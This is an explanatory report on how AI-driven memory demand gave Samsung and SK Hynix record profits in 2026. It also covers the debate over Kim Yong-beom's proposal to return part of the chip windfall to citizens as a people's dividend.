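# The Samsung and SK Hynix AI chip windfall and South Korea's people's dividend debate

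## The two chipmakers, the policy chief and the proposal

Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix are South Korean companies that make memory chips, which store data in computers. Both earned record profits in the first quarter of 2026, as builders of data centres for artificial intelligence bought memory faster than the industry could add supply. On 11 May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, then policy chief to President Lee Jae Myung, argued on Facebook that part of the gains from this boom should return to all citizens. He provisionally called the idea the people's dividend. South Korean politicians have argued ever since over whose money that would be and how long it would last. No such payment exists so far, but the leader of the ruling party revived the idea as a "K-Bonus" at the end of November 2026.

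### Memory chips and their makers

Memory chips come in two main kinds. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), a computer's working memory, is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower but keeps data without power, so phones and solid-state drives use it for storage. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of several DRAM chips with electrical connections running down through it. The stack sits right beside the processor, so far more data can move between them each second than between a processor and an ordinary memory module.

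An AI server needs all of these. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called parameters, which the processor has to read repeatedly to produce an answer. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes. A twelve-layer stack of HBM4, which dates from 2025, holds 36 gigabytes, so a model of that size needs six stacks just to hold its parameters. Speed matters as much as capacity, because processors have long been faster than the memory that supplies their data. *반도체산업, 위기에서 슈퍼사이클로* (2026), a magazine issue on the chip industry from the state-funded Korea Development Institute (KDI), presents HBM as the main remedy for this bottleneck. The data rate of each HBM connection rose from 1 gigabit per second in the first generation, in 2015, to 11.7 in HBM4.

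The model also has to keep a record of the text it has already processed, called the key-value cache. Lee Seung-woo, head of research at the brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities, argues in the same issue that this record has changed what memory is for. It grows with the length of a conversation, and much faster when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, pass work to one another and copy the context each time. Operators keep what the processor needs immediately in HBM and can hold the rest in ordinary server DRAM or on flash drives, which also store the training data and model files. SK Hynix's first-quarter sales fit this pattern, with increases in HBM, large DRAM modules for servers and solid-state drives for businesses, according to Bloomingbit's *SK Hynix First-Quarter Operating Profit Jumps Fivefold to $26 Billion*.

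Very few companies can supply these chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron of the United States hold almost the entire HBM market, according to estimates by the market researcher TrendForce that KDI reprints. SK Hynix had 59% of it in 2025, and TrendForce expects its share to fall to 50% in 2026 as the other two catch up. The same three companies make most of the world's ordinary DRAM, though CXMT of China is adding capacity. NAND has a few more producers, including Kioxia of Japan. Data centre builders facing high memory prices therefore have few other sellers to turn to, and new chip factories take years to build.

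Samsung sells phones, televisions and home appliances as well as chips, while SK Hynix sells little besides memory. Rupani (2026), in *Samsung postQ snapshot*, found weak spots in Samsung's HBM, displays and some consumer products even in its strong first quarter. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix posts fivefold profit surge in Q1, beats estimates* describes SK Hynix as the primary memory supplier to Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI processors. Both companies are very important to the national economy. Exports of semiconductors of all kinds came to $173.4 billion in 2025, 24.4% of South Korea's total exports, according to KDI.

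### Profits and taxes

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, investment gains and tax. Operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue. SK Hynix had first-quarter revenue of 52.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 37.6 trillion won, according to StorageNewsletter's *SK hynix* (2026). Its operating margin was therefore 72%. Net profit, which includes interest, investment gains and tax, was 40.3 trillion won. Net profit is usually smaller than operating profit, but SK Hynix's was larger because its gains outside its ordinary business exceeded its interest and tax.

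Excess profit is profit above some normal level, but participants in the debate have not agreed on how to define that level. Memory makers' profits swing between boom and slump, so the size of the excess depends mostly on which year is treated as normal.

Excess tax revenue has a firmer meaning. It is the tax collected in a year above the government's budget estimate for that year, though the estimate can change. According to KDI, the government originally budgeted for 390.2 trillion won in national tax revenue in 2026, then raised its forecast to 415.4 trillion in March while drafting a supplementary budget, a change to the year's budget that parliament must approve. If collections came to 450 trillion won, the excess would be 59.8 trillion against the first figure and 34.6 trillion against the second. Excess revenue is also different from a budget surplus, which is money left over after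 the year's spending, because a government can collect more than it expected and spend all of it.

Much of the dispute over Kim's proposal concerns the difference between taxing a profit and spending tax that is already due. Suppose a company pays a quarter of its profit in tax, and the budget office expects it to earn 60 won and pay 15. It actually earns 100 won and pays 25, so the treasury has 10 won of excess tax revenue. If the government gives that 10 won to citizens, the company still keeps 75 won. If parliament instead adds a special 20% tax on profit above 60 won, the company owes another 8 won and keeps 67. Shareholders bear the cost of the special tax, while spending the excess revenue leaves 10 won less for other uses, such as debt repayment or other public programmes.

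In its report on Kim's idea, Semafor noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other heads of AI companies have suggested some form of basic income funded by taxes on AI companies.

### Kim Yong-beom, the president and the parties

Kim is a career economic official who entered public service in 1987 and held posts at the finance ministry and the financial regulator, according to The Korea Times' *Lee appoints veteran economic bureaucrat as presidential policy chief* (2025). Jang's *Top office appoints national policy director, newly established fiscal policy adviser* (2025) adds that he worked as a senior economist at the World Bank and rose to first vice minister of economy and finance. After leaving government, he ran Hashed Open Research, the think tank of a blockchain investment firm, according to the profile site KoreaWho. President Lee brought him back into government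 as policy chief on 6 June 2025, in the first days of the new administration.

English-language papers translate Kim's title in several ways, including "presidential chief of staff for policy" and "director of national policy", but all refer to the same job in the presidential office, known as Cheong Wa Dae, or the Blue House. Kim oversaw economic, industrial and fiscal affairs and played a key part in tariff and investment talks with the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Presidential chief of staff for policy resigns amid criticism on economic policies* (2026). The post carries influence but no power to tax or spend. The Ministry of Planning and Budget, separate from the finance ministry since January 2026, drafts the budget, and the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, votes on it. Still, investors and reporters had learned to read Kim's Facebook page closely. His posts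 often showed where the president's advisers were heading before any official announcement, according to Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* Outsiders could not be sure which posts were policy and which were Kim thinking aloud.

Kim offered his resignation as policy chief on 31 August 2026, and Lee accepted it the next day. Critics at the time objected to a tax proposal that hit people who own a single home but live elsewhere, and to Kim's support for single-stock leveraged exchange-traded funds, which multiply the daily rise or fall of one company's shares. Neither The Korea Times nor Hankyoreh's *Blue House policy chief resigns* (2026) lists the dividend post among the reasons for his resignation. His successor, Ha Joon-kyung, is an economist who had been Lee's senior secretary for economic growth. *President appoints economic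 growth secretary as new policy chief* (Yi, 2026) quotes a presidential aide who credited Ha with building "fair growth" and a narrower gap between rich and poor into his growth strategy.

Lee belongs to the Democratic Party of Korea, which holds the majority in the National Assembly. He has long spoken of an "AI Basic Society", in which institutions spread the gains from AI because the technology may otherwise widen gaps in jobs and income. Before Kim wrote about the chip boom, some in Lee's party already wanted its gains to be shared. On 28 April Moon Geum-joo, a Democratic lawmaker who chairs a party committee on farming and fishing, asked the government to return part of the benefits to rural communities. Moon argued that farmers had accepted foreign competition in the trade deals that helped exporters, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026).

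The conservative People Power Party, the main opposition, attacked Kim's post within a day. In December it attacked the K-Bonus as a cash handout meant to win votes. Kim Min-seok, the Democratic Party chairman who proposed the K-Bonus, is a different person from the former policy chief.

### The proposal and its names

Kim published the post on the night of 11 May (some reports date it to 12 May) under a title that Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026) translates as "A Country at a Different Level: Korea's Long-Term Strategy for the AI Era". The post's central claim was that the gains of the AI boom rest on an industrial base that the whole population built over half a century, so part of them should return to everyone under a standing rule. The money would come from excess tax revenue, and Kim conceded that the idea was empty without it. He listed possible uses without choosing among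 them: start-up capital for young people, a basic income for farming and fishing communities, support for artists, larger pensions, retraining accounts, paying down the national debt, or saving the money in a state investment fund. He did not commit to cash payments. The presidential office called the post Kim's personal opinion.

The Korean name is *gungmin baedanggeum* (국민배당금). *Gungmin* can mean the nation, its people or its citizens, and translators have used all three. Asia Business Daily wrote "national dividend", Hankyoreh used "people's dividend", and Bloomberg Tax ran the headline *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026). Financial News used two versions on one afternoon, "National Dividend Scheme" at 3.20 and "Universal Citizen Dividend" at 6.30.

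The word "dividend" caused more trouble than the rest of the name. A dividend is ordinarily a company's payment to its shareholders out of profit, so a reader who knew only the name could easily suppose that Kim wanted Samsung and SK Hynix to pay the public directly. Press coverage was not always clear. The earlier Financial News article describes returning excess tax revenue to the public. The later one, *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026), first describes returning the companies' excess profits and mentions tax revenue only in the next sentence.

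The Future Response Fund, or Future Fund, and the K-Bonus came later. The Future Fund is the government's vehicle for investing the tax windfall. *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom* (Yi, 2026) reported the plan for it in July. The K-Bonus would be a payment to the public out of excess tax revenue. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim Bo-kyoung, 2026) reports that Kim Min-seok suggested it as household incomes were falling behind prices, and that it would need a supplementary budget.

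### Timeline, April to November 2026

- **23 April:** SK Hynix reports record first-quarter revenue, operating profit and margin (Bloomingbit has the announcement).
- **30 April:** Samsung Electronics reports first-quarter results well above analysts' forecasts, which Rupani puts down to demand for AI memory.
- **11 May:** Kim Yong-beom publishes the Facebook post that proposes a people's dividend.
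- **30 September:** The finance ministry's scheduled date for a new estimate of 2026 tax revenue; three days earlier Jun (2026), in *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*, reports that officials expect an excess of more than 50 trillion won.
- **30 November:** Kim Min-seok suggests a "national dividend or K-Bonus" from excess tax revenue, and Edaily's *또 김용범 국민배당금?* (2026) asks in its headline whether this is Kim Yong-beom's dividend again.

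## How AI memory demand produced the record profits of early 2026

Kim wrote his post eighteen days after SK Hynix published its first-quarter accounts and eleven days after Samsung did. Most of the increase in profit came from higher prices. SK Hynix sold about as much DRAM in the first quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025, and less NAND, but its average prices rose by about two-thirds for DRAM and about three-quarters for NAND.

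### The first-quarter accounts

Samsung Electronics (2026) reported revenue of 133.9 trillion won and an operating profit of 57.2 trillion for January to March, up from 93.8 trillion and 20.1 trillion the quarter before. Revenue grew 69.16% and operating profit 756.1% from a year earlier, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics posts 66% semiconductor operating margin in Q1* (2026). The year-earlier figures below are calculated from those rates, and the chip division's year-earlier revenue from a growth rate that Rupani reports. SK Hynix's figures come from its April press release, which StorageNewsletter reprinted, and from its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator in July for a planned Nasdaq listing.

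| Trillion won | First quarter 2025 | Fourth quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, revenue | about 79 | 93.8 | 133.9 |
| Samsung, chip division revenue | about 25 | 44.0 | 81.7 |
| Samsung, operating profit | 6.7 | 20.1 (chips 16.4) | 57.2 (chips 53.7) |
| Samsung, operating margin | 8% | 21% | 43% |
| SK Hynix, revenue | 17.64 | 32.83 | 52.58 |
| SK Hynix, operating profit | 7.44 | 19.17 | 37.61 |
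| SK Hynix, operating margin | 42% | 58% | 72% |
| SK Hynix, net profit | 8.11 | 15.25 | 40.35 |

Samsung's chip division brought in 61% of the group's revenue and 94% of its operating profit. Phones and network equipment earned 2.8 trillion won on revenue of 38.1 trillion, and televisions and home appliances earned 0.2 trillion on revenue of 14.3 trillion. Because these less profitable businesses lower the group's margin to 43%, the chip division's own margin of 66% is a better comparison with SK Hynix's 72%. The chip division also designs processors and image sensors and manufactures chips for other companies (foundry), but memory accounted for 74.8 trillion won of its 81.7 trillion in revenue, according to Rupani. Foundry earnings fell in the quarter, so memory alone probably had a margin above 66%.

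These margins are unusual even by the standards of the chip industry. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, had an operating margin of 58% in the same quarter, and Micron's was 67.6%, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reports 5x 1Q26 Profit Surge* (2026). The results are even more striking because demand for memory is usually lowest in the first quarter. SK Hynix made more operating profit in those three months than in all of 2024, when it made 23.5 trillion won.

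### Why SK Hynix's net profit exceeded its operating profit

SK Hynix's net profit was 2.7 trillion won higher than its operating profit. Net gains from outside its ordinary business added 14.0 trillion won, and income tax subtracted 11.3 trillion.

Most of those gains came from Kioxia, the Japanese NAND maker. In 2018 SK Hynix joined a consortium, led by the American investment firm Bain, that bought a stake in Kioxia from Toshiba. SK Hynix recorded a gain of 9.9 trillion won on its financial investments, mainly because Kioxia's market value rose sharply in early 2026. Dividends, again mostly from Kioxia, brought in another 4.0 trillion won, compared with 4 billion won a year earlier. SK Hynix also made a net 1.6 trillion won on currency movements as the won weakened, but it lost nearly as much, 1.5 trillion won, on bonds that holders could exchange for its shares. Its share price had risen,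 which made the right to exchange more costly to the company.

A valuation gain brings in no cash until the owner sells. SK Hynix held its Kioxia interest through two investment vehicles, one of which sold its last shares only in June 2026. SK Hynix attributes Kioxia's higher value to worldwide demand for memory, so the gain came from the same boom as the operating profit. But the gain could reverse with the stock market and has little to do with what SK Hynix earns by making chips. Operating profit is therefore more useful for tracking the boom from quarter to quarter.

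### From server orders to a shortage

An AI server needs HBM, ordinary DRAM and NAND, so every order adds to demand for all three. The ordinary DRAM works with the server's central processors, which schedule the work and prepare the data. Each new generation of server tends to need more memory of every kind. The market researcher Gartner, cited in the prospectus, estimates that memory for servers and data centres made up 43.1% of the memory market in 2025, up from 26.5% in 2020.

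Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, had been buying AI-specific servers mainly to train models. As they devoted more of their capacity to running finished models for users, they shifted towards general-purpose servers, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). They then ordered ordinary DRAM modules in many sizes, in addition to the HBM and very large modules they already wanted. SK Hynix also said in April that demand had spread from HBM to ordinary DRAM and NAND.

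Buyers had seen the shortage coming. In October 2025, SK Hynix said its HBM, other DRAM and NAND were all "virtually sold out" for 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). By January, American cloud companies were locking in manufacturing capacity and everyone else had to accept higher prices, according to a TrendForce survey reported in StorageNewsletter's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26*.

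Memory makers could do little to increase supply quickly. They build chips on silicon discs called wafers, inside cleanrooms, where filtered air keeps dust off the circuits. Cleanroom space limits how many machines a factory can hold, and therefore how many wafers it can process each month. TrendForce expected suppliers to increase output in 2026 mostly by moving to finer manufacturing processes, which fit more data on each wafer. The number of wafers could grow only slightly, through small improvements in factory operations.

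The previous slump is probably part of the reason for the lack of space. SK Hynix made a net loss of 9.1 trillion won in 2023 and spent 8.3 trillion on plant and equipment that year. That spending rose to 15.9 trillion in 2024 and 27.5 trillion in 2025, but when a company puts off a factory in a bad year, it still lacks that factory two or three years later, when demand may have recovered.

HBM then took up part of the space that remained. It is made of DRAM, so it competes with ordinary DRAM for wafers, and it needs more wafer area per gigabyte because the connections through the stack take up room on every chip and a fault in one layer can ruin the others. To use invented numbers, suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a day, and each wafer yields ten units of ordinary DRAM or five of HBM. If the factory switches 20 wafers to HBM, its output of ordinary DRAM falls from 1,000 units to 800,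 while it gains only 100 units of HBM. Total output falls by a tenth, even though the factory processes the same number of wafers.

Memory makers had a good reason to switch to HBM, which sold for more than five times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM in 2025, according to Gartner. All the large producers moved cleanroom space and investment towards HBM. SK Hynix lists this shift among the causes of the undersupply of ordinary DRAM, along with demand for server memory and for phones and computers that run AI on the device. Makers prioritized servers when allocating the ordinary DRAM they still produced, so the shortage was worst for manufacturers of phones and personal computers.

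HBM is less closely connected to the NAND shortage, since NAND is a different kind of chip with its own production lines. The Korea Times (2026) reports that concentrating capacity on HBM led to bottlenecks "even" in NAND, which is plausible because the two compete for a company's investment. The more direct cause was data centres' demand for large solid-state drives. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) reports that NAND makers were shifting their output from consumer products to those drives.

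New factories will eventually ease both shortages, but none could do so by early 2026. SK Hynix's building projects give an idea of the delay:

- **M15X, Cheongju:** The cleanroom of this extension opened in October 2025 and the first wafers went in during the first quarter of 2026, with output due to rise gradually. The plant mainly makes HBM and other high-performance DRAM.
- **Yongin:** Construction of the first of four planned factories began in February 2025, and SK Hynix expects to open its first cleanroom in the first quarter of 2027. It aims to open the first cleanroom of the fourth factory by 2033.
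- **A new NAND factory, Cheongju:** SK Hynix announced preliminary plans in June 2026 and aims to open the cleanroom in the first half of 2029.

After a cleanroom opens, the company still has to install and adjust the equipment and learn to make the chips with few defects before it reaches full production. Full production at a site like Yongin therefore takes longer than the two years from groundbreaking to a cleanroom. M15X, the only one of these projects processing wafers in early 2026, does little to help buyers of ordinary DRAM.

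### What buyers paid

Large customers buy memory at contract prices negotiated with the makers. TrendForce surveys these prices and publishes the change from the previous quarter. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45–50% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. They rose by another 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce reported in June.

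Memory prices rose more than even professional price analysts expected. In January TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM would rise by 55–60% in the first quarter and NAND by 33–38%. On 2 February it raised those forecasts to 90–95% for DRAM and 55–60% for NAND in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). The final figure for DRAM exceeded the revised forecast.

At the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges for the two quarterly price increases, ordinary DRAM that cost 100 won under contract in the third quarter of 2025 would have cost about 148 won in the fourth quarter and about 288 won in the first quarter of 2026.

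Prices could rise this far because the richest buyers cared most about getting the chips. A data center operator that has paid for a building, power and processors earns nothing from them until the memory arrives. SK Hynix's head of DRAM marketing, Park Joon-deok, told investors that customers were "prioritizing volume over price", according to The Investor's *Chipmaker smashes Q1 records, upbeat on memory upcycle outlook*. Once cloud companies agreed to pay more, phone and computer makers had to match them or lose their share of the supply.

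Estimates of the increase in memory prices are all very large, but they differ partly because they cover different products and periods. In March, Gartner forecast that the average price of ordinary DRAM in the first quarter would be 136% higher than a year before, or about 2.4 times as high, while TrendForce's contract figures imply that it nearly tripled in six months. Reuters cited TrendForce data showing first-quarter rises of nearly 83% for some DRAM products and roughly 160% for certain NAND products.

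SK Hynix's prospectus gives rounded figures for the average price the company received across everything it sold. It also gives the volume in bits of memory.

| Change from the previous quarter | Fourth quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM, contract price, whole market (TrendForce) | up 45–50% | up 93–98% |
| SK Hynix, average DRAM price, including HBM | up by a mid-20s percentage | up by a mid-60s percentage |
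| SK Hynix, DRAM volume | up by a low single-digit percentage | flat |
| SK Hynix, average NAND price | up by a low-30s percentage | up by a mid-70s percentage |
| SK Hynix, NAND volume | up about 10% | down about 10% |

Both companies gave their products some of the credit in their April announcements. Samsung listed technological leadership first among the causes of its record memory results and higher prices second. SK Hynix pointed to larger sales of its "high-value-added products". Selling more of its expensive products does raise a company's average price, even if no individual price rises. But better products can't explain much of the increase, because contract prices for ordinary DRAM nearly doubled across the whole market in one quarter, including for customers of companies with older technology. Revenue at Taiwan's Nanya, which makes mature types of DRAM, rose 60% from the previous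 quarter, according to TrendForce.

The exchange rate doesn't explain much either. Memory makers sell in dollars and report in won, so a weaker won increases their reported revenue. But the won averaged 1,465.6 to the dollar in the first quarter of 2026, about 1% weaker than the 1,452.0 of a year earlier, while SK Hynix's revenue tripled.

### How much of the increase came from HBM

Samsung's accounts show that most of the money behind its record profits in early 2026 came from ordinary DRAM and NAND rather than HBM, the best-known product of the AI boom. In the first quarter, Samsung had DRAM revenue of 52.1 trillion won, including 3.3 trillion from HBM, and NAND revenue of 22.7 trillion, according to Rupani. HBM was thus about 4% of Samsung's memory revenue, with ordinary DRAM at 65% and NAND at 30%. Memory revenue had risen by roughly 56 trillion won in a year. Even if Samsung had sold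 no HBM in early 2025, HBM could account for at most 3.3 trillion of that increase, or 6%.

Samsung is an extreme case because it was weak in HBM. SK Hynix led the market, with 56.4% of worldwide HBM revenue in the first quarter, according to estimates by the research firm IDC in the prospectus. SK Hynix's results for the quarter don't separate HBM from other DRAM. DRAM as a whole brought in 40.7 trillion won, or 77% of revenue, and NAND brought in 11.6 trillion, or 22%. For 2025, Gartner puts the worldwide HBM market at $33 billion and TrendForce puts SK Hynix's share at 59%, which implies HBM revenue of roughly $20 billion, or about 28 trillion won at the year's average exchange rate. That would be more than a third of the company's DRAM revenue of 74.9 trillion won. The estimate combines two firms' data and could be off by several trillion won, but HBM was clearly a large business for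 SK Hynix before the price surge began, and StorageNewsletter calls it the company's main source of growth in 2025.

HBM slowed SK Hynix's DRAM revenue growth relative to its competitors in early 2026. HBM contract prices were lower in 2026 than before, according to TrendForce, while ordinary DRAM was becoming much more expensive. SK Hynix, which had the largest share of HBM in its shipments, increased its DRAM revenue by 62.5% from the previous quarter in dollar terms, compared with 81.6% for Micron and 93.4% for Samsung. The table above shows the same effect, with SK Hynix's average DRAM price rising by about two-thirds while contract prices for ordinary DRAM almost doubled.

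Price data for late 2025 are harder to interpret. TrendForce calculated that contract prices for HBM and ordinary DRAM combined rose by 50–55% in the fourth quarter, slightly more than for ordinary DRAM alone. HBM itself could have become more expensive, or buyers could have bought more of it, which would raise the combined average because HBM costs several times as much per gigabyte. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose much less that quarter, by a percentage in the mid-20s.

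SK Hynix's prospectus gives a more optimistic account of HBM prices than TrendForce does. It cites Gartner's finding that the average HBM price grew at double-digit annual rates throughout 2024 and 2025, and an expectation that the "robust pricing trend" would continue for several quarters. However, SK Hynix wrote the prospectus to sell shares, and Gartner's forecasts date from March. TrendForce's June report is stronger evidence for early 2026 because it describes prices in a quarter that had already ended, and its account fits the three companies' revenue growth.

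Samsung's managers told analysts in April that ordinary DRAM had overtaken HBM in profit margin for the time being, and that they expected the gap to narrow in 2027, Rupani reports. Makers nevertheless kept producing HBM. SK Hynix said its customers' HBM needs for the next three years already exceeded what it could supply, and that it was balancing capacity between HBM and ordinary DRAM, according to TrendForce. Moving wafers back to ordinary DRAM would have earned SK Hynix more in the short run but put its position with Nvidia and other HBM buyers at risk.

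HBM therefore mattered in early 2026 largely because its production used wafers and made ordinary DRAM scarcer. Most of the additional revenue came from selling ordinary DRAM and NAND at scarcity prices. As a rough estimate from the table, if SK Hynix's DRAM prices rose by 65% on unchanged volume and its NAND prices rose by 75% on 10% less volume, DRAM of all kinds accounts for about 16 trillion won of the increase in its quarterly revenue and NAND for about 4 trillion.

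### Why 93% of the added revenue became profit

SK Hynix's costs hardly changed while its prices soared. Operating costs here are simply revenue minus operating profit.

| SK Hynix, trillion won | Fourth quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 32.83 | 52.58 | +19.75 |
| Operating costs | 13.66 | 14.97 | +1.31 |
| Operating profit | 19.17 | 37.61 | +18.44 |

Operating profit rose by 18.44 trillion won on 19.75 trillion won of additional revenue, so about 93% of that revenue became profit. Revenue rose by 60%, costs by 10% and profit by 96%.

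A memory factory costs about the same to run whether its chips sell for a high price or a low one. The company has already paid for the building and machines, and it spreads their cost over years as depreciation. Each wafer needs the same engineers, gases, chemicals and electricity. Making more chips would require more materials, but SK Hynix's DRAM volume was flat and its NAND volume fell. Raw materials, supplies and consumables, which do not become more expensive when chips sell for more, came to 3.0 trillion won in the quarter, a fifth of operating costs.

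Judging by its quarterly changes, SK Hynix sold over a third more DRAM and around 50% more NAND than in the first quarter of 2025, and the average price of each more than doubled. Revenue rose by 34.9 trillion won and operating profit by 30.2 trillion, so 86% of the added revenue became profit, a smaller share than between the last two quarters. Operating costs rose by 4.8 trillion won, or 47%, as the company bought more materials, depreciated more equipment and spent two-thirds more on research and development. The boom itself also added to costs, because SK Hynix pays its employees a share of profits. The company gives a large increase in the bonuses it set aside as a reason for higher labour costs.

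SK Hynix's first-quarter profit also reflects only a small part of what the company is spending to expand. It paid 7.7 trillion won for plant and equipment in the quarter, about half as much as its total operating costs. It will deduct most of that sum as depreciation in later years, whatever memory prices are then.

Samsung's chip division had an even steeper increase, with revenue rising by 37.7 trillion won from the fourth quarter to the first and operating profit by 37.3 trillion, or 99% of the additional revenue. That percentage is a less reliable measure of how much additional memory revenue becomes profit, because the division also includes foundry and chip design, and one-off costs had reduced foundry earnings in the fourth quarter. Still, Samsung and SK Hynix make the same kinds of chips in the same kinds of factories, and nearly all of the price increase became profit at both companies.

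Fixed costs also magnify the fall in profit when prices drop. In the first quarter of 2023, SK Hynix's DRAM volume fell by around 20% and its average price by a high-teens percentage. The company lost 9.1 trillion won that year, before the boom. At a 72% margin, prices would have to fall much further before a company lost money, but if volume stayed the same, its profit would still drop by almost as many won as its revenue.

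### The second and third quarters

Prices kept rising after Kim's post. At the end of March, TrendForce had forecast that second-quarter prices would rise 58–63% for ordinary DRAM and 70–75% for NAND, on top of the first-quarter increases. Samsung's second-quarter figures below come from Samsung Electronics (2026), and its third-quarter figures come from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

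| Samsung, trillion won | Revenue | Operating profit | Chip division revenue | Chip division operating profit | Chip division margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 93.8 | 20.1 | 44.0 | 16.4 | 37% |
| First quarter 2026 | 133.9 | 57.2 | 81.7 | 53.7 | 66% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 171.5 | 89.5 | 127.5 | 89.2 | 70% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 195.3 | 107.4 | 147.1 | 106.5 | 72% |

By the summer, chips were almost Samsung's only source of profit. The rest of the group contributed 3.5 trillion won in the first quarter, 0.3 trillion in the second and 0.9 trillion in the third. Samsung buys memory for its own phones, and its phone and network business made a profit of 2.8 trillion won in the first quarter but lost money in the next two. In the third quarter, Samsung's memory revenue alone was 140.7 trillion won, and prices rose for every use of memory, led by servers, according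 to *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026).

Samsung's chip division kept 78% of its additional revenue as operating profit in the second quarter and 88% in the third, both lower shares than in the first. Money set aside for employee incentives explains some of the second-quarter drop, since Samsung mentions it in its comments on foundry earnings. Samsung's operating profit also grew by less each quarter, rising 37.1 trillion won in the first, 32.3 trillion in the second and 17.9 trillion in the third.

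SK Hynix's second quarter was strong again, but revenue was slightly below analysts' expectations because DRAM sales were weaker than forecast (Ansari and Kyal, *SK Hynix postQ*, 2026). NAND did better. According to TrendForce's *Press Center* (2026), data centres' demand for solid-state drives had caused a shortage across the NAND market, and the combined revenue of the five largest listed brands rose 77% from the first quarter to the second. Items outside the ordinary business again increased SK Hynix's net profit.

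In the third quarter SK Hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion, a margin of 80%, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Analysts had expected 77.0 trillion. HBM played a larger part in this quarter's growth, as shipments of the new HBM4 generation increased, along with server memory and solid-state drives for data centres. Samsung was also selling more HBM4. Both companies expected demand to keep exceeding supply in 2027.

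Samsung Electronics (2025) reported an operating profit of 12.2 trillion won for the third quarter of 2025, and SK Hynix's was 11.4 trillion, for a total of 23.6 trillion. Their combined profit rose to 39.3 trillion in the fourth quarter and 94.8 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, the latest figure available when Kim proposed the people's dividend. By the third quarter of 2026 it had doubled again, to 190.7 trillion.

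## Kim Yong-beom's argument from chip profits to a people's dividend

In his Facebook post, "A Country at a Different Level", Kim granted that exports were strong and share prices were rising, but he thought people who explained this by the usual economic cycle would often get it wrong. He believed that AI was changing what kind of economy South Korea had, and he did not treat the first-quarter profits as part of an ordinary boom. His case for a people's dividend depends partly on that belief, though less than it first appears to.

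### The steps of the argument

Asia Business Daily and Financial News translated long passages of the post. Put in order, the argument in those passages runs as follows:

1. AI is a new kind of industrial infrastructure as well as a software industry, and South Korea is at the centre of building it.
2. Each new use of AI needs more memory than the last. Data centres for training models came first. Then came systems that run finished models, AI agents, "sovereign AI" (systems that a country controls itself), and robots and other "physical AI". New uses add to the old demand instead of replacing it, and the equipment needs constant upgrading.
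3. South Korea is unusually well placed to supply all this, because it makes memory chips, batteries, displays, precision machinery, power equipment and factory automation. The United States leads in design and platforms but has a limited manufacturing base. China manufactures on a huge scale, but other countries may not trust it as a supplier.
4. South Korea may therefore turn from an exporter that rises and falls with the cycle into a "technology monopoly economy", which keeps earning excess profits because what it sells stays scarce.
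5. Such profits go mainly to people who already have access to productive assets, and the market does not spread them by itself.
6. The boom can also bring the government record excess tax revenue.
7. The gains rest on an industrial base that the whole population built over half a century, so they are not the achievement of particular companies alone.
8. Part of the gains should therefore return to all citizens, under a principle that the country settles in advance.

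Kim presented the economic forecast as a hypothesis. He wrote that South Korea could earn lasting excess profits for the first time if the changes in memory demand were structural, meaning they would outlast the current boom.

Growing demand alone would not keep memory prices well above costs. If memory makers could expand as fast as their customers' needs, competition would push prices back down even while sales rose. Kim argued that the industry has several barriers at once: the technology is hard to master, very few companies have it, governments treat the supply chain as a matter of national security, and customers keep needing better products. He thought memory was turning from a commodity into a strategic layer of infrastructure.

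"Monopoly" is imprecise here, since Samsung and SK Hynix compete with each other and with Micron. A few sellers can keep prices high for a long time if none expands too quickly, but high prices give each a reason to expand.

The breadth of South Korean manufacturing is also hard to connect to the record profits, which came from memory chips. Kim called the country's manufacturing capability something close to "geopolitical leverage", and batteries and power equipment may give South Korea influence. But a country can have influence over a supply chain without earning excess profits from it. The forecast of a technology monopoly economy therefore depends much more on memory than Kim's long list of industries suggests.

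### The KOSPI post and the tax forecasts

Three days earlier, on 8 May, Kim had published a post about the stock market and the budget. Financial News translates its title as "At the Threshold of KOSPI 7,500 and 10,000". The KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, had just risen above 7,500, and Kim considered 10,000 a realistic prospect. He complained that the government bases its fiscal outlook on GDP growth forecasts, which do not capture this kind of chip boom well. He thought a record tax surplus could build up as a result.

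A forecast could underestimate tax revenue by so much because most of the increase in chip profits came from higher prices. Real GDP excludes the effect of price changes, so it would show little of this increase. But companies pay tax on their nominal profits, which had soared, so a revenue forecast based on real growth would be far too low.

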